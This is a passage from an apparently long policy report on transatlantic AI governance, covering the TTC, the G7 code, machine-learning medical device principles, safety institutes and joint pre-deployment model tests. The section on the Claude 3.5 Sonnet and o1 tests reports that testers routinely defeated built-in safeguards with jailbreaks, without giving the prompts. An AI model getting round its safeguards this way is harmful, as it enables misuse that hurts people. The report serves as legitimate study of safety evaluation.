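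The second text is the G7's code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. Margrethe Vestager, one of the TTC's European chairs, had called for a voluntary code at the council's meeting in Sweden in May 2023. The G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, then developed one through the Hiroshima Process, named after that year's summit. G7 leaders endorsed the code on 30 October.

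Under the code's eleven points, developers should test models for risks before and after release, report publicly on their capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect models against theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and no authority can fine companies for ignoring it. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use an OECD reporting framework to publish accounts of how they apply the code. These accounts are easier to compare than separate company policies, but they do not replace the documents that the AI Act requires.

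### Documents without commitments

Critics doubted early on that the TTC could achieve much. Just before the roadmap appeared, Lee-Makiyama and Baker argued in *The Tech and Trade Council* that it had failed to meet unrealistic expectations while new disputes added to old ones. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered it an important platform but thought its non-binding nature limited its impact. Chatham House's *What is the TTC?* added that such a framework makes it hard to trade concessions across fields, as negotiators do in trade talks. The Congressional Research Service reported that some members of Congress also complained of "talk" rather than "action".

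Supporters replied that discussion had to come first. Omaar, in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, welcomed the roadmap as a practical way forward. The joint list described terminology as a necessary basis for technical standards, and the roadmap presented shared terms as the first step towards comparable measurements. Others pointed out that officials need time to build working relationships.

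The supporters were right that agreeing on terms had to come first, because two laboratories cannot compare their measurements of bias if they define it differently. But the TTC made little visible progress beyond this step, and its vocabulary left out words on which legal duties depend, such as "risk" and "harm". The TTC also lacked two conditions that made recognition of drug inspections possible: legal authority to accept the other side's work, and an assessment of the bodies whose work a regulator might accept. It could still pursue the more modest aim of helping the people who write standards and tests.

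### The last meeting and after

The sixth and last ministerial meeting took place in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had described it in advance as the "capstone". Ministers published the second edition of the joint list, announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, and promised to consult companies and others about the TTC's future.

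The TTC's future depended on the American election in November, and no ministerial meeting followed. By February 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade Relations* (2025) described the TTC in the past tense, as a forum of the Biden years. It seems to have lapsed without a formal decision to close it. A legally binding agreement, like the one from 1998, would have required one side to give notice to end it.

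Relations have since worsened. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes a loss of trust that hampers even technical work, although the two sides' policies on AI governance and children's online safety are gradually moving closer. He writes that European officials see the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as the turning point.

The EU still uses this format with other partners. Its trade and technology council with India met for the third time in July 2026, and the two sides agreed to explore a joint roadmap on AI, according to *India-EU TTC Advances Tech, Clean Energy, Trade Cooperation* (2026).

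## 2021 to 2025: common principles for machine learning in medical devices

In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles for medical devices that use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. The three agencies added principles on planned software updates in October 2023 and on transparency in June 2024. The EU took no part in this work, but it is a member of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that adopted its own version of the ten principles in January 2025.

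None of these texts is legally binding, but planned updates have legal effect in the US because the FDA can approve a plan for them together with the device.

### The ten principles

The agencies call their subject "good machine learning practice". In shortened form, the principles in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) are:

1. Experts from several disciplines contribute throughout the product's life.
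2. Developers follow good software engineering and security practices.
3. Study participants and data represent the intended patients.
4. Training data are independent of test data.
5. The reference data, which supply the correct answers, come from the best available methods.
6. The model's design suits the available data and the device's intended use.
7. Developers focus on how well the human and the AI perform together.
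8. Tests show how the device performs in clinically relevant conditions.
9. Users receive clear, essential information.
10. Manufacturers monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining.

The agencies meant the list as a foundation for the Forum and standards bodies, and it contains no test methods or pass marks. Some principles, such as secure software engineering, apply to any medical software. Those on data, testing and monitoring address the more specific problem that a model can do well in a developer's test but badly in a hospital.

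### Why a good test result can mislead

A model can learn features of its training data that have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose the developer of the stroke software has several scans from each patient and splits the scans at random. Scans of the same brain then end up in both the training and test data, and the software can score well by recognising patients it was trained on. Similarly, if most of the stroke cases come from one hospital with its own make of scanner, the software may learn to recognise the scanner instead of signs of stroke.

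The developer can prevent the first error by keeping all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set, and can reveal the second by testing on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Errors like these are why the agencies tell developers to consider patients, sites and data acquisition as possible sources of dependence.

Representative data matter because a single accuracy figure is an average over the patients in the test. Suppose the software detects 95% of strokes in patients under 80 but only 70% in older patients. It would detect 92.5% of strokes overall if a tenth of the stroke patients in the test were 80 or over, and 82.5% if half of them were. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 11 studies of AI for heart disease, 9 of which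 found significant differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups.

Even representative data are of little use if the answers labelled as correct are wrong. Almarie and colleagues also describe a widely used American algorithm that estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost. It systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were, because spending also reflects unequal access to care.

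The principle on testing the human and the AI together exists because a doctor usually makes the final decision. Suppose the software and a radiologist each miss 10% of strokes. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about 1% of strokes. If they miss the same strokes, the software adds nothing. A joint test, unlike separate tests, can distinguish between these situations. It also shows whether radiologists ignore correct alerts after too many false ones, or become careless with scans that the software did not flag.

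Monitoring is necessary after the test because, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains, new kinds of patients, clinical practices and measurement conditions gradually make a static model less accurate. Existing reporting systems may not detect this. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline because nobody has to report it. The maker of the stroke software would also need final diagnoses from hospitals, since its own records show the alerts but not the strokes that the software missed.

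### How a change control plan works

Retraining can restore a model's accuracy, but it can also introduce new errors, so a significant change to an authorised device may require another review. In 2024, the median review of an AI device on the 510(k) route took 151 days, according to Almarie and colleagues. Manufacturers generally keep their models fixed after authorisation.

A predetermined change control plan, approved with a device, lets the manufacturer make the model updates it describes without a new application. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans. The three agencies followed with five principles in MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). Plans should be limited to specific changes, manage risk, be based on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the device's whole life. The agencies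 added that jurisdictions may use plans in different ways, so FDA approval of a plan does not authorise an update in Canada or the UK.

A plan has three parts. Suppose the maker of the stroke software expects to retrain it for two new models of scanner.

The description of changes lists the two scanners and the parts of the model the maker may alter. Every change has to stay within the device's intended use, which here is flagging suspected strokes in adults for a radiologist to review, so the plan could not cover detecting tumours, scanning children or working without a radiologist.

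The protocol describes how the maker will carry out and check each update. It specifies where the new scans will come from, how the maker will keep test patients out of the training data, and which results the update must achieve before release. It also covers how the maker will inform hospitals, detect a failed update, and stop it or return to the previous version.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits of the changes against their risks and shows how the protocol controls those risks. For example, training on data from new scanners might make the software worse on old ones, so the maker would test it on both. The maker also has to consider the combined effect of changes, because five updates that each lower accuracy by one percentage point could each look harmless compared with the previous version but together lower it by five points.

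The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan and meets its criteria. A change that goes beyond the plan may need a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that, under the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, a plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn autonomously or for a maker to replace the model at will. Plans can also cover only changes that the maker can foresee when it applies, which excludes many improvements that a fast-moving company will want to make.

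### An invented acceptance test

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the protocol allows an update only if the lower 95% Wilson bound on sensitivity is at least 85%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software detects. The Wilson bound is the lower end of a range of plausible values for the true sensitivity, given the test result. If the software detects a share p of n diseased cases, the bound is:

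(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% range.

If the updated software detects 360 of 400 strokes in a test, or 90%, the lower bound is about 86.7% and the update passes. If it detects 90 of 100, the rate is the same, but the lower bound is about 82.6% and the update fails.

The smaller test leaves more room for the true sensitivity to be below 85%, though it does not show that the software is any worse. Under the criterion, the maker bears the burden of that uncertainty. The software would have to detect at least 92 of 100 strokes to pass, but only 354 of 400 (88.5%). A maker can therefore improve its chances of passing by collecting more cases.

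A plan with only this criterion would be inadequate. Software that raised an alert on every scan would have a sensitivity of 100%, so the plan also needs a minimum specificity, the share of healthy cases in which the software correctly raises no alert. Software could also meet the criterion while performing poorly on one group of scans. If 40 of the 400 strokes were on scans from older machines, the software could miss 10 of those 40 and still pass by detecting 330 of the other 360. If the previous version had detected 95% of strokes, an update that detects 90% would pass while making the device worse.

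The protocol should also limit repeated attempts. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck. If the maker tested 20 such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, used stricter criteria for a real update under an FDA-approved plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated software had to meet the original device's preset targets for sensitivity and specificity. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The makers also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in patient subgroups.

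### Information for users

The third set of principles, MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), expands on what users should know about a device. The agencies define transparency as the degree to which a maker clearly communicates appropriate information, including how the model reaches its output when that is known. They encourage makers to disclose known biases, the uncertainty of results and any patient groups for which there is too little data.

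They also address when and where people need this information. A hospital choosing between products may want detailed test results, while a radiologist at work may need only a short warning on the screen. The stroke software could show such a warning when a scan comes from a type of machine that was missing from its training data.

### The Forum's version

The Forum published a draft of its principles for consultation in July 2024 and completed the final text on 27 January 2025. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) called the final principles "practically identical" to those of 2021. They cover the same subjects in the same order, but several changes in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) could affect how a company tests a device.

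| Subject | Three agencies, 2021 | Forum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Appears under several principles | Opens the first principle, which also uses the EU's term, "intended purpose" |
| Representative data | Clinical studies, training and testing | Training, testing and monitoring, with geography and medical condition among the patient characteristics to consider |
| Tests on outside data | No separate provision | More extensive for devices with higher risk |
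| Correct answers | From the "best available methods" | "Fit-for-purpose", with recorded reasons for the choice |
| Human and AI together | Applies where the model has a "human in the loop" | Applies to devices generally and covers overreliance, autonomy and foreseeable misuse |
| Monitoring after release | Models can be monitored | An "appropriate level of ongoing monitoring", according to risk |

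The new wording on human use is broader because it also covers a device that acts without a doctor's review. The references to risk give regulators more discretion. A maker of low-risk software could argue for fewer outside tests, though the Forum does not say how many are enough.

Adoption does not oblige the Forum's members to do anything specific. The Forum describes the principles as a "call to action" to regulators and standards bodies, but it sets no deadline and does not require members to report or to change national rules. The document has no equivalent of the five principles on change control plans, although the AI Act has its own provision for changes that a provider defines in advance.

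The EU and the US gained a common starting point for guidance and standards. FDA's web page *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* now presents the Forum's document as building on the 2021 principles. The Forum has begun to add detail in its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), an April draft that links the principles to stages in a device's life and gives examples of common performance metrics.

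### Thresholds and evidence

The principles require a sample of "adequate size" and "appropriately independent" data, but define neither term. They also do not set a minimum sensitivity or specify when a manufacturer must run a new clinical study instead of testing on old scans. A single pass mark for all devices would make little sense, since a missed stroke does more harm than a slightly inaccurate measurement of a healthy organ. But without more specific guidance for each type of device, each assessor has to decide what evidence is enough.

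American and European assessors can apply the principle on representative patients in the same way and still set different requirements, because it refers to the device's intended patients, who may differ between markets. A test set from American hospitals could represent American stroke patients well, but a European assessor could reasonably ask whether it also represents local patients and scanners. The maker could reuse its test method and American results but might have to collect more scans.

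It is difficult to tell how far authorised devices meet the principles. Almarie and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for all 168 machine learning devices that it authorised in 2024:

| Information in the public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 49 | 29.2% |
| Patients' sex | 73 | 43.5% |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 26 | 15.5% |
| A predetermined change control plan | 28 | 16.7% |

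These figures show how little the public can check, but they do not measure compliance. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* points out that manufacturers may give the FDA detailed information that never appears in the summaries, partly for confidentiality. Sensitivity and specificity are also unsuitable for some devices, such as software that sharpens images. The low number of change control plans is unsurprising because the FDA issued its first final guidance on them only in December 2024.

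Reporting of race or ethnicity did improve. An earlier review that Almarie and colleagues cite found this information for only 3.6% of the 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Because that period began long before the principles existed, the comparison cannot show whether the principles caused the improvement.

Public evidence was also limited in Europe. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues that predates the 2021 principles. It found that only 36 of 100 AI products with a CE mark had peer-reviewed evidence of their performance.

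### Generative AI

The Forum added a paragraph on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It warned that manufacturers may build devices on foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies control, and that the performance of these devices may be harder to demonstrate. The stroke software either raises an alert or does not, so a developer can count its errors. A system that answers patients' questions can give endlessly varied answers, so testing a sample of them may miss the dangerous ones.

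The FDA proposed a different approach in an August 2026 discussion paper. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), it is considering an evaluation loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the foundation model on its own, and would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences could be.

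This is still an early idea. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions. Some of the questions concern master files, which let a supplier give the FDA confidential information directly. Such files might help a device maker that cannot see inside the foundation model it uses. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

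The FDA issued the paper on its own, but American and British regulators discussed their work on frameworks for generative AI at a conference in Boston on 20 October, as RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported. Before the event, Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, said of AI devices in general that close collaboration with the FDA and other regulators would be "critical". According to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), the MHRA is recruiting a liaison officer to the FDA under a joint programme announced in June. It also plans to expand its routes for relying on or recognising decisions by the FDA and other trusted regulators, though for now both agencies will continue to make their own decisions.

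## 2023 to 2025: safety institutes and agreements to test models

While device regulators wrote principles for medical software, other officials prepared to test frontier models, which no agency had to approve before release. In November 2023, the UK brought governments and developers together at Bletchley Park to discuss the models' risks. The US and the UK each founded an institute to test models, agreed to cooperate, and tested two models together in late 2024. The testing continued after both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

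### The Bletchley summit

Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them or because developers fail to control them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and accepted that their policies might differ. The declaration doesn't set common rules or require anyone to test models.

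On the second day, a smaller group made up of the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, met ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed on the importance of testing new models for national security, safety and societal risks before and after release. Governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated the models developed in their countries. They also planned to share the results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

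This division of labour resembles the one for drug factories, in which each side inspects the factories in its own territory and reads the other's reports. But drug factories operate on both sides of the Atlantic, whereas most frontier AI developers are American, so nearly all the reports would come from the US government. No government at Bletchley promised to accept another's findings. To assess an American model itself, a country needed its own testers and the developer's permission.

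Britain and the US both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, largely to give their governments the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, Time reported. The British institute's first task was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. No law required developers to take part. The British institute later described "real engagement" from the leading companies, but this is its own account and does not show how much access each company gave.

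### Two agreements in one week

On 1 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. In her statement to the UK Parliament (2024), Donelan presented it as a way to follow through on the Bletchley commitments. Later that week, at the last meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute announced a dialogue.

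| Subject | US-UK memorandum | EU-US dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A shared approach to evaluations, and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | Discussion of benchmarks; no joint test |
| Staff | The institutes would explore exchanges of personnel | Meetings between leaders and experts |
| Information | Sharing across all the institutes' activities, subject to laws and contracts | Scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends |
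| Wider aims | International standards for testing, and similar partnerships with other countries | Progress on the joint roadmap of 2022 and on compatible standards |

The memorandum took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce. Neither government could realistically have taken the other to court for failing to run the promised test. The published summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), does not discuss legal status directly, but it lists what the institutes "intend" to do, which is the usual language of an agreement without legal force.

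The memorandum's reference to contracts matters because developers give the institutes access to unreleased models by agreement. If a developer's contract with the American institute restricts who may see the test results, the memorandum does not override that restriction. To see them, the British institute would need permission or its own agreement with the developer.

The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) described a narrower scope for the EU-US dialogue than some officials did. According to Trend, the council's co-chair Margrethe Vestager said the dialogue would cover testing, benchmarks, methods and how to interpret each side's regulatory approach. At the first session, on 11 July, officials discussed watermarks for AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure and weather models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute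 and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). These are reasonable subjects for scientists, but they have little to do with whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The dialogue also lost its political sponsor when the council lapsed.

### What a regulator and a voluntary tester can share

Cooperation between the EU's AI Office and the American institute, now CAISI, would have been awkward even without the change of government in Washington, because the office enforces a law while the institute depends on developers' consent.

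Suppose CAISI finds that a simple trick defeats an unreleased model's safeguards against questions about biological weapons. If it sends the details to UK AISI, British testers can try to reproduce the result and help the developer fix the problem. If it sends them to the AI Office, the office could use them as evidence that the developer has not reduced a systemic risk. The developer's lawyers would probably then advise it to give CAISI less access next time. CAISI cannot compel access, so it could lose more information by sharing than the AI Office would gain.

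The EU also faces obstacles to sharing information with the US. The AI Office can demand confidential documents from a developer, but it may use and disclose them only as EU law allows. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. CAISI is not a regulator, and an informal dialogue does not count as a confidentiality arrangement. A developer might also object if the AI Office passed the developer's documents to an American body that works with intelligence and defence agencies.

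The two can still exchange test methods, software, public benchmarks and general findings about how models fail. They could share results on a particular model if its developer agreed, but they cannot easily pool everything they know about an unreleased model. The UK avoids much of this problem because UK AISI also has no power to punish a developer.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

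UK AISI tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, as an Anthropic co-founder recalled in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The US institute signed its first agreements with developers that August. In the autumn, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

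Both developers gave the institutes access for a limited period and received the findings before release. The institutes ran separate tests and helped each other with methods and interpretation. Staff tried the model on practice tasks, checked the results for faults in their own set-up and adjusted the instructions before running the full set of tasks.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to take actions. The testers' program sent it a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, and the program ran it in an isolated computer environment and returned the output. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the American hacking test of o1, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges and could generate up to 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

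The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figure in brackets is the best score among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
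| US: improving machine learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Two figures are given for o1 because two official documents differ. NIST's summary gives 36%, which would make o1 look clearly worse than its predecessors at this task, while the full report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, level with the best older model.

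Several other differences are too small to mean much. On the American hacking test, Claude scored 32.5% against 35%, a gap of one challenge out of 40, and a score of that size has a standard error of about seven percentage points. o1's result is more interesting because the model solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three on cryptography that none of them had.

In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Claude scored below human experts on most of them, but with access to specialised software it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best older models and also improved with such software. UK AISI also tested biological capabilities in the joint exercise but did not publish its findings.

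The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. Both could routinely get past the built-in protections they tested by using jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. They also acknowledged that the US and the UK can differ on what counts as a harmful request, so testers who agree on a method may still disagree on what counts as a failure.

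Neither exercise decided whether a model could go on sale. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a few kinds of capability in a short time and on a small budget, and users with more time would probably find better techniques. The version of o1 they received lacked some of its final safeguards. It also had trouble using tools, a problem the testers partly corrected. Most of these limits would make a model look less capable than it was.

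The scores also differed between the two tests. No model in the published summary of the Claude test scored above 36% on Britain's apprentice-level challenges. A month later, an older model reached 46% on what seems to have been the same set. The institutes may have improved their agents or compared different models, but a reader comparing the two reports could mistake a change in the test for progress in AI. Both models are now obsolete, and the tests are mainly useful as a record of how the two governments worked together.

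The cooperation seems to have been technical as well as diplomatic. According to the o1 report, the American testers rebuilt their hacking test to run on Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI had developed and released publicly, so the two institutes could run each other's tests without rewriting them first.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley testing statement agreed to cooperate as a group, endorsing the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted their technical methods to be complementary and interoperable, and listed steps that they "may" take, such as exchanging evaluations and data, monitoring incidents and sharing information about models. They also said they aimed to form an international network.

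The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as its first chair. It had ten founding members: the US, the UK, the EU, France, Canada, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but the last founding place went to Kenya, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

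The members chose four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. They agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, iterative and reproducible. These criteria are largely uncontroversial, but they don't specify what to measure. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had also led a pilot test of a public model from Meta. This test fits the one promised in the US-UK memorandum better than the two pre-release exercises do.

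Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to the US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The US was to provide $3.8 million of this through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled the following year. It is unclear how much of that money reached researchers.

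### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on 17 May 2024, the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Marcu, 2024, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*). States outside the organisation can also join.

The Council of Europe convention treats governments and companies differently. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking other appropriate measures. The obligations include a framework for managing risk and legal remedies for people whose rights an AI system has affected. A party doesn't have to apply any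 of this to activities that protect its national security, which leaves out much of what CAISI and UK AISI test for.

Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reviews the available negotiating documents and finds that the parties lowered the level of protection during the negotiations. Letting each party choose how to cover private companies made it easier for states with different legal systems to sign, but two parties can now both comply while requiring quite different things of the same developer.

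By October 2026, 21 parties had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. They include the US, the UK and the EU, as well as Canada and Japan, which signed in February 2025. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Norway has also said that it will apply the convention to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

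The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so three member states and one more signatory still have to ratify. For now, the convention imposes no new duties on American developers in any market. If it takes effect, their duties under it in the EU would mostly be ones that the AI Act already imposes.

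### Paris and the new names

Governments split at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, over a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China and India, signed it, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but the US and the UK did not.

The US and UK had different reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. A British official denied that the UK wanted to please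 the US, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The UK did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The British objection is easy to reconcile with joint testing, because the UK government wanted more attention to security, which its institute worked on. The US government questioned the value of multilateral agreements in general, which was harder for other governments to work around.

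Days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and its research on frontier models.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the main US government contact for companies that want their models tested. It kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained tasks focused on national advantage: comparing American models with foreign ones, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and promoting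 American dominance in international standards.

CAISI has a duty to resist foreign regulation, which makes it a more difficult partner for the EU than for the UK, which has no general AI law. An American expert who helps the AI Office improve a test could be helping it regulate American companies.

The institutes continued testing under their new names. OpenAI described voluntary work with both in 2025, including security tests of whole products and attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse. It said this work had improved security. OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than the 2024 reports, which set out methods and scores, because a company choosing its own examples is likely to pick successes. The account also does not show that the two institutes tested together. In September 2025, CAISI also published a critical evaluation of systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

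### The technology deal and its suspension

During Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. In its section on AI, the new US administration explicitly supported the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. The institutes would develop good practice in measuring AI models, work on standards, improve their understanding of the most capable models and exchange staff.

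These tasks are largely the same as those of April 2024, but described in terms of security and measurement instead of safety. The Trump administration had now endorsed them, so the partnership no longer depended on a document that Biden's cabinet had signed.

Unlike the 2024 memorandum, the deal was to operate only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade agreement. The US government suspended it in December 2025, frustrated by the pace of trade talks in which it wanted concessions on matters such as Britain's digital services tax and food standards. None of these disputes concerned AI testing, but including the institutes' work in a trade package had given American negotiators a reason to hold it up.

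The suspension may have done little practical damage, because the 2024 memorandum is a separate document and the suspension did not require the institutes to stop talking or end their agreements with developers. It is harder to tell whether it disrupted planned staff exchanges or joint projects, because neither institute publishes a full account of their contacts.

### How much of the cooperation survived

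The name changes are not the only evidence for the view that cooperation has weakened. In 2024, ministers backed joint work with the UK, the EU and the Network, and the institutes published long reports on named models within about a month of release. By the end of 2025, the council that had sponsored the EU dialogue no longer existed, and the US had suspended its technology deal with its closest partner. Even if no rule forbids it, staff at a technical body can find it risky to share early results with foreigners when their own ministers treat AI as a contest.

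Technical work arguably survived, since the institutes kept what they need to test models. CAISI kept its first agreements with developers and later signed others with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Network also continued, though its members removed "safety" from its name in December 2025. The new missions brought the American and British institutes closer together in one respect, because both now concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Their testers already had the most to offer each other in these areas of AI safety.

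The second case is stronger for the US and the UK, but only for a narrow kind of cooperation. Their testing bodies examine similar models for similar dangers and both depend on developers' consent, so they have good reasons to compare methods whatever their governments call the subject. The argument is weaker for the EU, whose dialogue with the American institute had less to build on and is further complicated by the AI Office's enforcement powers.

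The US government had still not published its framework for hacking tests in September 2026. This also created a practical difficulty for developers who dealt with both institutes, because they could not tell from public documents whether one set of results would satisfy both.

The UK and US were working together more closely and more publicly on medical products. The MHRA's plan for a liaison officer to the FDA is a firmer commitment than the 2024 memorandum's promise to "explore" staff exchanges.

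## 2024 to 2026: joint tests and a common evaluation method

The Network's members have different powers and duties. The EU's AI Office enforces a law, for example, while CAISI and UK AISI need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. Even so, members ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and in July 2026 the Network published shared advice on testing models.

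Members mostly tested models that anyone could download, so no institute had to pass on a developer's secrets. They aimed to compare test methods rather than judge the models, and in the second and third exercises they did not say which model earned which score. Usually one or a few institutes ran the model, and others translated the tasks, graded the answers in their own languages or analysed the records.

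| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | The same nine as in February |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Languages | English, and 14 languages in one test | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
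| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language, and 119 hacking challenges |
| Graders | Software | One AI model and human annotators | Two AI models and human annotators for fraud and data leaks |

### The pilot: three scores for one model

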